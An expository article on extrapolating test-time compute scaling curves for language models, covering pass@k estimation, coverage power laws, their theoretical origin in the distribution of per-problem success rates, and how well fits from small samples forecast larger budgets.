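# Extrapolating test-time compute scaling curves, and where they flattened

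## What a test-time scaling curve measures

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a trained language model uses to answer a question. Whoever runs the model can increase it without changing the model, by asking the same question a hundred times instead of once, letting the model reason for 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 500, or giving it tools and letting it work on a task for hours. More compute often improves the answers. When researchers plot accuracy against the logarithm of compute, the points often fall close to a straight line, which can be extended to predict accuracy at a thousand times the compute. How reliable that prediction is depends first on what the vertical axis measures, which varies more between studies than the shared name "test-time scaling" suggests.

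Parallel scaling divides the compute budget among several independent attempts at the question, and a selection mechanism then picks the final answer from the candidates (*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, 2025). Sequential scaling uses the budget for one longer attempt, in which the model reasons further, revises a draft, or takes more steps as an agent (a model that acts through tools and sees the results). Many systems mix the two. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that easier questions did best with purely sequential work, while harder ones often did best with a mix. A scaling curve therefore measures a model combined with a particular method, and changing the method can change the curve.

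### Three curves from the same samples

A sample is one independent attempt at a problem. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sample is correct, for one problem or averaged over a benchmark. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. A user who wants one answer needs a way to choose among the samples, and selection accuracy is the share of problems for which the chosen answer is correct.

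A made-up benchmark of four problems shows how much these measures can differ. The model solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and the second in 40%, and its wrong answers to both never repeat. It solves the third in 10% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer in all the others. It never solves the fourth.

| Samples per problem | Return one sample at random | Return the most common answer | Coverage |
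|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 35% | 49% | 66% |
| 100 | 35% | 50% | 75% |

Picking one of a hundred attempts at random is no more accurate than making a single attempt, so that curve is flat. Majority voting, which returns the most common answer, makes nearly all its gains by the tenth sample. It solves the second problem but permanently fails the third, where the same wrong answer outnumbers the right one nine to one. Coverage keeps rising as correct answers to the third problem appear, but it stops at 75% because no number of samples solves the fourth.

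A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a candidate answer, such as unit tests, a proof checker or another model. An oracle verifier never errs, so the user can discard every wrong sample and final accuracy equals coverage. Without an oracle, coverage is only an upper bound on accuracy, and *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) treats it that way for mathematical word problems. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses final accuracy as coverage times the rate at which the selection method turns a covered problem into a correct submission. In the bottom row of the table, majority voting converts two out of three covered problems, so final accuracy is 75% × 2/3 = 50%.

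Real gaps are of a similar size. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of OpenAI's programming model Codex on 164 hand-written Python problems. One sample per problem solved 37.7% of them. Drawing 100 samples and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token, roughly the model's most confident output, solved 44.5%. Keeping a sample that passed the unit tests solved 77.5%, but this needs an oracle in a strong sense, because the same tests were used to pick the answer and to grade it.

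Small procedural choices also affect the results. Yang and colleagues saved three candidate programs for each of 500 model-task pairs, then compared rules for selecting among them. Picking the program that passed the most public examples gave 453 correct submissions. Letting the model judge its own candidates gave 376. Keeping the first available program whenever the judging step failed to return a usable choice recovered 61 of the missing correct submissions.

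### Estimating coverage from a limited number of samples

The crude way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples per problem and see whether any is correct, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues draw N samples instead, with N at least as large as k, count the correct ones, c, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The denominator counts every group of k samples that one could pull out of the N. The numerator counts the groups that contain only wrong samples. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random group of k has no correct answer in it, and averaging the result over problems gives the coverage of the benchmark.

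Suppose the model has made 10 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. There are C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups of three attempts, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%. Using the observed success rate of 2 in 10 instead gives 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. This second method gives too low an estimate on average because it amounts to drawing samples with replacement, so the same failure can count twice in one group. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when the number of attempts, N, is more than five times the group size, k. The first method uses their formula, which is unbiased. Its average over all the sets of N samples that the model might have produced is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the problem's true pass@1.

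The formula works only up to k = N. Estimating coverage beyond that point requires an assumption about how hard the remaining problems are, and the data may constrain that assumption very little. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that the pooled success counts from N samples per problem generally do not determine coverage at larger k, however many problems the benchmark contains. They calculated the possible range for Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on 128 mathematics problems. Even if the distribution of success counts at 16 samples were known exactly, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 samples could be anywhere from 0.09% to 16.8%. The estimate from the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues had drawn was 6.7%.

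A good pass@1 does not guarantee good coverage either. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with three problems. One set of samples solves them with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90% per attempt, the other with 5%, 10% and 25%. With one attempt per problem, the first set solves 53% of the problems on average and the second 13%. With 20 attempts, the first set solves only 67% and the second 84%, because the first set almost always solves its two easy problems by then but still has only about a 2% chance of solving the hard one.

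### Reading a logarithmic axis

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 samples is as wide as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. OpenAI's 2024 chart for its reasoning model o1 made this kind of plot familiar. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, calls it a "log-x chart" and warns that it makes results look better than they are. A straight line on the chart means that every equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required by the same factor, even though it looks like steady progress. With repeated sampling, this happens because each further problem often takes exponentially more compute once the easy ones are solved, as *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes.

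Take a model that scores 60% at some starting budget and gains 5 points with every tenfold increase:

accuracy = 60 + 5 × log₁₀(budget ÷ starting budget)

A model that scores 60% at its starting budget and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase will score 70% at 100 times the budget, but needs 100 million times the budget to reach 100%. If the first run cost $1 per problem, those runs would cost $100 and $100 million per problem. At still larger budgets the formula gives impossible scores above 100%, so the line has to bend before then, but the formula doesn't specify where. Brown and colleagues fitted an exponentiated power law to their sampling curves. Forethought's essay observes that these curves look quite straight between about 20% and 80% and flatten outside that range, forming an S. A straight middle section is therefore weak evidence about the top of the curve.

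The same chart can also mislead when it is used to compare methods. A method that reaches every accuracy with a tenth of the compute shifts the example line one step to the left, which adds 5 points at any given budget. Doubling the slope adds 10 points at a hundredfold budget and more after that. The essay counts a steeper slope or a higher level at the top as substantial progress, and a leftward shift as less. That seems right if the question is what very large budgets can achieve, though a user with a fixed budget may care only about the shift.

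Which method looks more efficient can depend on the unit of compute on the axis. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a 32-billion-parameter model on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. One long chain of reasoning used tokens more efficiently than voting over parallel samples, but parallel sampling could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because separate attempts can run side by side. The axis may also show the maximum compute allowed rather than the amount used. Models often stop early, so Yang and colleagues report the tokens and dollars each method used alongside its budget.

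### Plateaus, ceilings and declines

A plateau is a part of the curve where a larger budget adds little or nothing within the tested range. A ceiling is a level that accuracy cannot pass at any budget under the given setup. In a decline, extra budget makes the delivered answers worse. People say "the curve flattened" for both plateaus and ceilings, but the difference matters a great deal to a forecaster.

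Plateaus are also hard to identify. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, classifies the remaining growth as weak when the slope over the last doubling of the budget is below 1 point per tenfold increase. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold step, so the threshold is a gain of about 0.3 points over that doubling. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, each of the study's curves is based on 12 problems with five runs apiece. One success is therefore worth 1.7 points, so a single run that succeeds late decides whether the curve counts as growing.

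In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) use a statistical test to locate the plateau. They compare neighbouring budgets on the same tasks and place the plateau where the gains stop being statistically significant. If every step brings a significant gain, the plateau lies beyond the measured range. For the open model Qwen3-235B on search tasks, they put it at 112,000 tokens of context because the step to 128,000 brought no significant gain. But that step enlarges the budget by only a seventh. A curve that rises by 5 points for each tenfold increase in budget would gain 0.3 points across it, far too little to detect with the 189 tasks they used, so the test cannot distinguish a flat curve from a slowly rising one.

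A curve that stays flat over a long stretch has not necessarily reached a ceiling. If a model solves half the problems in a benchmark on one attempt in two and the other half on one attempt in 100,000, coverage reaches 50% by the tenth sample and is still at 50.5% after a thousand. It then climbs to about 82% at 100,000 samples and to nearly 100% at a million. Calling a plateau a ceiling requires a reason beyond its flatness, such as the fourth problem in the table above, which the model never solves, or the third, where voting favours a wrong answer. The test procedure can also impose a limit. McFadyen and colleagues point out that turn caps and timeouts can produce an apparent plateau, and the evaluator can remove this kind of limit by lifting the cap.

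Whether a scaling curve can decline depends on the metric. Coverage cannot fall as k grows, because an extra sample never removes a correct one. The main curves of McFadyen and colleagues cannot fall either, because each run gets credit from the moment it first submits its best answer and keeps that credit whatever happens next. When they instead scored the runs that received no feedback by their first or last submission, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a correct answer and then abandoned it. Li and colleagues started a fresh run at each budget and forced the agent to keep working until the budget was gone. Accuracy often levelled off or fell as the budget grew.

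If a curve is still rising where testing stops, it could keep rising, flatten or fall at larger budgets. Suppose the example model scored 60%, 65% and 70% at 1, 10 and 100 times the starting budget, and testing stopped there. At 10,000 times the starting budget, it might score 80%, 71% or 62%. A curve leading to any of these scores can pass exactly through the three measured points, so fitting the curve more carefully can't show which score is right.

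### What counts as a successful forecast

A forecast from a scaling curve can be tested only against results at larger budgets than those used to fit the curve. It succeeds if the curve comes close to those results, with the same model, problems and scoring rule. A close fit to the original points is not enough. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) argued that, for the laws relating a model's error to the scale of its training, the parameters that best fit the observed points do not, in general, extrapolate best. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also recommends checking the residuals, which are the differences between the points and the fitted curve. If the residuals follow a pattern instead of scattering randomly, the formula may be missing a change of regime, even if the residuals are small.

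Often the large-budget results already exist, so the forecaster can withhold them from the fit and use them to check the predictions. This is called a backtest. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) give their fitting methods an average of 1 to 100 samples per problem and compare the predictions with coverage measured from 10,000 withheld samples per problem.

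For the example model, a line through the first three points forecasts 80% at 10,000 times the starting budget. A measured 79% would support the forecast and 71% would count against it, however straight the first three points were. A shorter-range forecast is a weaker test. At twice the largest fitted budget, the same line predicts a gain of only 1.5 points, so a forecast of no change would do almost as well.

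## The coverage law for repeated sampling and where it comes from

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early and unusually large experiment with repeated sampling, in which a DeepMind system wrote up to a million programs for each programming contest problem. Contests penalise wrong submissions, so the system could submit only ten programs per problem. It ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded the roughly 99% that failed. The best version of the system then clustered the remaining programs by their behaviour on generated inputs and submitted one from each of the largest clusters. The paper's metric, 10@k, is the share of problems the system solves with ten submissions chosen from k samples.

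Their results for 117 problems, all published after the training data ended, were:

| Size of model | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| 9 billion | 16.9% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
| 41 billion | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 41 billion, with clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Li and colleagues concluded that both 10@k and coverage rise approximately log-linearly, with 10@k "bending down slightly" at large budgets. They also found that the slopes are steeper for larger models, and warned that further gains soon become prohibitively expensive.

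"Slightly" understates the bend, since in every row the last tenfold increase in samples brought only about half the gain of the first. A straight line through the best system's first three results predicts 37.1% at a million samples, but the measured result was 34.2%. The same extrapolation overshoots by 2 to 3 points in the other rows. These gaps amount to only two or three problems out of 117, and all four rows share the same problems, so the evidence for a bend is modest.

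The bend may be weak evidence about coverage, because Li and colleagues saw it in 10@k, where the system has to pick ten programs from a growing pool that survived filtering. Their coverage curves stayed closer to straight. Coverage still had some limit within the tested range, since on nine of the 117 problems none of the 41-billion-parameter model's million programs passed even the example tests.

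### Coverage from one sample to ten thousand

Brown and colleagues measured coverage more widely than the AlphaCode work, which tested one system on one kind of problem. They ran ordinary language models on five tasks. They drew 128 math word problems each from GSM8K (school level) and the harder MATH, and used 130 problems from MiniF2F-MATH, which are written in the language of the proof checker Lean. They also used 140 contest problems from CodeContests, the dataset built for AlphaCode, and the 300 real GitHub software issues in SWE-bench Lite. The models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, except on SWE-bench Lite, where the researchers stopped at 250 to limit costs because each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing code.

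Coverage rose on every task. On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, an average gain of about 17 points per tenfold increase in attempts. The best published system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On MATH, coverage for the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000, while majority voting on the same samples gained almost nothing over that range.

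Much weaker models improved too. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a more than 300-fold increase. The 7.1% is ten problems out of 140, and the pass@1 of 0.02% corresponds to roughly 280 correct programs among 1.4 million attempts. Pythia-160M, which is less than a tenth the size of Gemma-2B, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Only the final answer had to match on MATH, so lucky guesses count, and a model this small probably made some.

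The exception was the Pythia family on CodeContests, where eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters solved no problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability would, in principle, reach 100% coverage with unlimited samples. Their own CodeContests runs don't quite meet that condition. At each step the sampler considered only the most likely tokens, which together made up 95% of the probability, so it could never write some programs. This matters little in practice, because nobody could draw enough samples to expect a solution to a problem that the model solves once in 10³⁰ attempts.

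### The fitted formula

Brown and colleagues borrowed the form of their law from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which had used a power law to relate the average logarithm of the pass rate on coding problems to training compute. They replaced training compute with the number of samples k, and the pass rate with coverage c:

log c ≈ a·k^b, or equivalently c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

The logarithm is natural, and a and b are constants that they fitted separately for each model and task. At k = 1 the formula reduces to c = exp(a), so a is the logarithm of coverage with a single sample and must be negative. b must also be negative for coverage to rise with k. As k grows, k^b then shrinks towards zero and c approaches exp(0), or 100%. Anyone who extrapolates the formula therefore assumes that the model will eventually solve every problem, whatever negative values a and b take.

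The formula explains the nearly straight middle section that Forethought's essay describes in these curves. The slope of c against log k is |b| × c × (−log c). It is greatest where coverage is 1/e, about 37%, and stays above 80% of that maximum from 20% to 60% coverage. At 90% coverage the slope is about a quarter of its peak, so a line drawn through the middle of the curve will overshoot even if the formula is exactly right.

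Brown and colleagues fitted a and b to the measured coverage at about 40 values of k, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale up to 10,000. Every point on a curve comes from the same set of samples, so the 40 points carry much less information than 40 separate experiments would. Because the fit used the whole range of k, its agreement with the data does not test how well the law forecasts coverage.

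The formula sometimes fails even as a description. Brown and colleagues call their law less exact than the laws relating a model's loss to its training compute, "most strikingly on MiniF2F-MATH". On that task, the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct visibly departs from the fitted one.

They also compared models from the same family. On a logarithmic axis, the coverage curves looked like copies of one S-shaped curve, shifted sideways. To check, they slid each curve left until it started at the pass@1 of the family's best model, and the curves then roughly coincided. If the pattern holds, raising coverage from, say, 20% to 40% takes about the same multiple of the sample budget for any two models in a family, even though the weaker one needs many more samples to reach 20%.

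This can be reconciled with the AlphaCode finding that larger models have steeper slopes. An S-curve starts flat and then steepens. Over the same range of budgets, a weak model may still be on the flat part while a stronger one has reached the steep part, so their slopes differ even if the full curves have the same shape.

### Exponential on each problem, a power law on average

The formula fits well enough to need an explanation. Measured coverage rises gradually as the number of attempts grows by a factor of 10,000, while the obvious calculation predicts a much faster rise. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. With p = 1%, this chance is 90% after 10 attempts, 37% after 100, and 0.004% after 1,000. A benchmark made of such problems would therefore go from largely unsolved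 to almost completely solved between 10 and 1,000 attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) described and solved this puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Using the Pythia samples on MATH from Brown and colleagues, they first plotted each problem separately and found the expected exponential on every one. This result was almost guaranteed, since the attempts were independent by design. But if each problem follows an exponential and the average does not, the slow growth must come from how p varies between problems.

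Suppose a model makes k attempts at every problem in a large benchmark. If its chance of solving a problem on a single attempt is p = 10/k, the chance that all k attempts fail is about e^(−10), or 0.005%. If p = 0.1/k, that chance is about 90%. So the unsolved problems are, roughly, those with p below 1/k. Raising k tenfold lowers this threshold tenfold, and the gain in coverage depends on how many problems lie between the old threshold and the new one. If the benchmark has a long tail of ever harder problems, each tenfold increase in k leaves a fixed fraction of the remaining problems unsolved, which means the unsolved share falls as a power law in k.

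The exact version takes four steps. Let f(p) be the density of success rates, so the share of problems with rates between two values is the area under f between those values.

1. The expected share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, taken from 0 to 1.
2. For large k only small p contributes, and there (1 − p)^k is very close to e^(−kp).
3. Assume that near zero the density behaves like f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1), with C and b positive. Substituting u = kp turns the integral into C·k^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du. The remaining integral no longer involves k. It is the gamma function Γ(b), a fixed number for any given b.
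4. So U(k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b). Coverage is 1 − U(k), and −log(1 − U) is close to U when U is small, so −log c follows the same power law.

From here on, b is positive and the exponent is −b, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' notation. Brown and colleagues' b is the same number with the opposite sign.

The law is easy to check when difficulty is spread uniformly. If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, then f(p) = 1, so b = 1. The integral in the first step can then be solved exactly and gives U(k) = 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. If the hardest problems are removed, so that p is uniform between some positive minimum and 1, the unsolved fraction eventually falls exponentially instead of as a power law, at a rate set by the hardest problems that remain. The easy and middling problems don't affect the exponent.

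### The two theorems

Schaeffer and colleagues prove the connection in both directions. The symbol ~ below means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1.

*A power-law tail is sufficient.* Suppose that for all p between 0 and some δ > 0,

f(p) = C·p^(b−1) + O(p^(b−1+θ)),

where b, C and θ are positive and the last term is an error that becomes negligible as p approaches zero. Then, as k grows,

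−log c(k) ~ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b).

If the density of success rates follows a power law near zero, the negative logarithm of coverage also follows a power law at large budgets, and the first power law's exponent determines the second's.

*A power-law tail is necessary.* Suppose instead that −log c(k) ~ A·k^(−b), with A and b positive. Then, under mild conditions on f,

f(p) ~ (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1) as p approaches zero.

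No other smooth distribution of difficulty produces this curve. The conditions rule out wild oscillations near p = 0 and a lump of problems at exactly p = 0. The premise already excludes the lump, because −log c can shrink to zero only if coverage goes to 100%. The theorems explain the power law for benchmarks where the model can solve every problem, but they give no reason to believe that a particular benchmark is one of these.

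There are two further differences between the theorems' setting and a real curve. The theorems describe the limit of large k, whereas Brown and colleagues fitted their formula from k = 1 upwards. At small k, most of the benchmark is still unsolved and the shape of the whole distribution matters. The theorems also need a continuous density, while a benchmark of 128 problems has a smallest non-zero success rate. Once k is well past the reciprocal of that rate, coverage approaches its limit exponentially, so the power law can hold over a wide range of k but not indefinitely.

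The fit on MiniF2F-MATH may be bad because a model's success rates on 130 formal proofs aren't distributed as the theory requires, though Schaeffer and colleagues don't examine that case. The rates could bunch together, leave gaps between levels of difficulty, or be zero for many theorems. Any of these would bend the curve away from the formula.

### What the fitted exponents mean

For the Pythia models on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues report values of a and b in the formula −log c = a·k^(−b). The last three columns below come from putting their values into the formula.

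| Model | a | b | Formula at 1 sample | At 10,000 | At 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8.026 | 0.194 | 0.03% | 26% | 58% |
| Pythia-160M | 6.591 | 0.280 | 0.14% | 61% | 87% |
| Pythia-1B | 5.452 | 0.315 | 0.43% | 74% | 93% |
| Pythia-12B | 4.113 | 0.370 | 1.6% | 87% | 98% |

For Pythia-160M, the measured values were 0.27% at one sample and 57% at 10,000. The formula is off by a factor of two at one sample and about 4 percentage points too high at 10,000, which is tolerable for a formula with two parameters over four orders of magnitude. The last column is extrapolated. The formula predicts that Pythia-160M would need about 11 billion samples per problem to reach 99%.

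All the exponents are well below 1, so the density of success rates rises steeply as the rate approaches zero. With b = 0.28 and small p, about 52% of the problems with success rates below p also have rates below p/10. Of every hundred problems that the model solves less than once in a thousand attempts, it would solve about 52 less than once in ten thousand, compared with ten if success rates were spread uniformly.

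The exponent b also grows with model size, so the "same shape, shifted sideways" pattern is only approximate. Shifting a curve along the logarithmic axis multiplies k by a constant, which changes a in the formula but not b, so curves of the same shape would have the same exponent. Across the seven Pythia models that Schaeffer and colleagues list, b rises steadily from 0.194 to 0.370. Part of this rise could be an artefact of fitting an imperfect formula to different parts of an S-curve. Taken at face value, though, larger models start higher and also have a thinner tail of near-impossible problems, consistent with what AlphaCode's developers had seen.

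Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by estimating the exponent in two ways. They fitted the coverage curve directly, and they also fitted a smooth distribution to the success rates of the individual problems and read the exponent off its lower tail. With all 10,000 samples per problem, the two estimates agreed closely for the Pythia models. Both use the same counts of correct answers, so their agreement is more a consistency check than independent confirmation. It does show that a simple smooth distribution describes these 128 problems well enough to recover the exponent.

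Even 10,000 samples per problem don't reveal the far end of the tail, so the limit Singh and Singh proved applies here too. Methods for forecasting coverage differ mainly in how they fill in this unobserved part.

Schaeffer and colleagues offer two guesses about why success rates follow such a distribution. Benchmark designers deliberately include a spread of difficulty, because they learn little from a test that is all easy or all impossible. There may also be a selection effect, in which researchers pay more attention to curves that form a neat power law. Neither guess depends on how language models work. If they are right, b is specific to the model and the set of problems, so an exponent measured on MATH gives little guidance about another benchmark. Adding harder problems to the same benchmark would also change b.

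### Levi's alternatives

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had reached a similar law earlier by a different route. His starting point is a model that has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it. The chance of failure varies from problem to problem according to a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. One parameter, β, controls how many problems have failure rates close to 100%. Averaging over the distribution gives, for large k,

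c(k) ≈ 𝒜 × (1 − constant × k^(−β)).

The exponent β plays the same role as Schaeffer and colleagues' b. Levi fitted the full version of the formula to Brown and colleagues' curves and found typical β values of about 0.35, close to the exponents for the larger Pythia models.

The new element is the factor 𝒜, the highest coverage the model can reach. Levi added it because real language models are not perfect memorisers. The formula now treats a share 1 − 𝒜 of the problems as never solvable and applies the power law to the rest. This makes it better for extrapolation, at least in principle, because it can level off below 100%. But the data may hardly constrain 𝒜. While a curve is still climbing, a low ceiling with a thin tail beneath it can look very much like a high ceiling with a thick tail.

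Levi also proposed a second model, in which every problem is equally hard and the attempts resemble each other. Later attempts then add less and less, and k attempts are worth only

k_eff = 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ)

independent ones, where κ measures how quickly new attempts stop being new. With κ = 0.5, for instance, 10,000 attempts count as about 199. Coverage is then 𝒜 × (1 − q^k_eff), where q is the chance that a single attempt fails. At large k this version also came close to the measured curves.

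So a good fit to the coverage curve does not show which mechanism produced it. The first model better explains the data of Brown and colleagues, because they drew their attempts independently and the success rates of individual problems visibly differ. Levi presents the second model only as an effective description. It could still matter for systems whose attempts influence each other, and it extrapolates differently. If κ is greater than 1, the sum k_eff converges to a finite number, and coverage levels off below 𝒜 however many attempts the system makes. With κ = 2, an unlimited number of attempts would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

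### A straight line that stops

A benchmark with four equal groups of problems shows what all this means for extrapolation. The model solves problems in the first group with probability 0.5 per attempt, those in the second with probability 0.01, and those in the third with probability 0.0001. It never solves any in the fourth. Coverage after k samples is the average over the groups:

c(k) = 1 − ¼ × (0.5^k + 0.99^k + 0.9999^k + 1)

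Suppose a researcher has measured coverage up to 10,000 samples, the budget that Brown and colleagues used. The table shows the true values and two curves fitted to the first five. One is a straight line in log k, and the other is the exponentiated power law c = exp(−1.99 × k^(−0.169)), fitted by least squares on logarithmic scales.

| Samples per problem | True coverage | Straight line | Power-law formula |
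|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 27.4% | 26.8% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 41.1% | 39.9% | 40.0% |
| 1,000 | 52.4% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| 10,000 | 65.8% | 66.1% | 65.6% |
| 100,000 | 75.0% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 75.0% | 92.3% | 82.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 75.0% | 105.4% | 87.7% |

Both curves stay within 1.5 points of the five measured values. At 100,000 samples the line is 4 points too high, but the power law is almost exactly right, so a backtest of the power law over that tenfold step would have succeeded. True coverage does not change after that, so at a million samples the power law is 7 points too high and the line is 17 points too high. After another tenfold increase, the line exceeds 100%.

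The near-straight climb comes from the spacing of the groups. A group with success rate p is about 10% solved after 0.1/p samples, 63% solved after 1/p, and almost completely solved after 10/p. The second group therefore makes most of its gains between about 10 and 1,000 samples, and the third, which is the last, between about 1,000 and 100,000. More generally, coverage is log-linear when every tenfold range of success rates holds the same share of the problems. Schaeffer and colleagues also work out this case, using a density proportional to 1/p between a lowest and a highest success rate. At large k the unsolved share falls exponentially, apart from a factor of 1/k, so it does not end as a power law. If the rates run from 0.00001 to 1, coverage gains about 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in samples until the budget approaches 100,000, and then levels off abruptly.

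In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that if the model never solves a share π₀ of the problems, coverage converges to 1 − π₀, which is 75% in the example. They also prove that coverage is lower than the average success rate would imply whenever problems differ in difficulty and more than one sample is drawn. The average pass@1 in the example is 12.8%. If every problem had that success rate, ten samples would solve 74% of them. Actual coverage is 27%, because most of the average comes from a group of problems that is already nearly solved.

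The first five measurements contain almost no information about the fourth group. If the model could solve those problems once in a million attempts, coverage would be at most a quarter of a point higher at every budget up to 10,000 samples, which is too little to detect on a benchmark of 128 problems. Coverage would then reach 77% at 100,000 samples, 91% at a million and practically 100% at ten million, where the original benchmark would still be at 75%.

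## How well small samples predicted coverage at larger budgets

Most forecasters have far fewer than 10,000 attempts per problem to work from. Kazdan and colleagues backtested forecasts made from smaller samples, using at most about 1% of the 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, where an attempt succeeds if it gets the model to comply. They used three to six models for each dataset, and their main comparisons run up to 1,000 attempts per problem.

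### Extending a line on logarithmic axes

The simplest of the three methods has these steps:

1. Use the n attempts per problem to estimate coverage at several budgets k, none larger than n.
2. Take logarithms of coverage and of k, and fit a straight line by least squares.
3. Extend the line to the target budget and convert back.

This method did worst. Its forecasts often diverged, and Kazdan and colleagues cut those above 100% back to 100% before computing errors. A line fitted to the logarithm of coverage can exceed 100%, unlike Brown and colleagues' formula. If coverage is 10% at one attempt and 30% at ten, the line triples it with every tenfold increase in attempts, which gives 90% at 100 attempts and 270% at 1,000.

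Least squares wrongly treats the points on a coverage curve as independent and equally reliable. The points all come from the same attempts, so an unlucky batch shifts them all in the same direction. For a single problem, the number of correct attempts determines the entire estimated curve.

The points also differ greatly in precision. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and a researcher draws 100 attempts, the estimated chance that one attempt fails will be about 99%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The estimated chance that all 100 attempts fail will be either 0% or 100%, depending on whether any attempt succeeded, with a standard error of 48 percentage points. Averaging over many similar problems shrinks both errors but leaves their ratio the same. Ordinary regression still gives the two estimates equal weight.

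The third fault would remain even with perfect measurements. The power law describes the curve at large k, while the regression uses small k. Take a made-up benchmark on which the miss rate, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts, is

0.9·k^(−0.6) + 0.1·k^(−0.1)

The first term represents a large group of problems that the model solves fairly quickly, and the second represents a small group with a much larger share of hard ones. A forecaster measures the miss rate at 1 and 10 attempts and draws a line through the two points on logarithmic axes.

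| Attempts per problem | True miss rate | Line through the first two points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 12.0% | 9.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.3% | 0.9% |

At 10,000 attempts the model misses five times as many problems as the line predicts. The two terms are equal at k = 81, so someone who stops at ten attempts has mostly measured the term that is about to stop mattering. By 10,000 attempts the second term accounts for 92% of the misses. Even a line through the true values at 100 and 1,000 attempts predicts 3.5%, which is still too low. (The formula only illustrates the arithmetic. A model that truly missed everything at one attempt would never improve.)

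### Fitting the distribution of success rates

The other two methods first estimate how success rates vary across problems, since that distribution determines coverage at every budget. Schaeffer and colleagues' version, the discretized beta fit, works like this:

1. Record the share of correct attempts for each problem, out of N.
2. Choose a family of distributions, such as a beta distribution rescaled to end at some maximum success rate, and cut it into bins of width 1/N.
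3. Find the parameters that make the observed number of problems in each bin most likely.
4. Average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution to get coverage at budget k.

The fit uses bins because some problems have no correct attempts. If a model fails a problem 100 times, its success rate on that problem could be 0.5% or 0.0005%. The fit only has to place the right number of problems below 1%, and the shape of the distribution determines how their success rates spread within that range.

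Schaeffer and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, for which they knew the true exponent of the power law. The method's relative error in the exponent was about ten times lower than that of regression, which means it needed 100 to 10,000 times less sampling compute for the same accuracy. It also did well when the fitted family differed from the one that generated the data.

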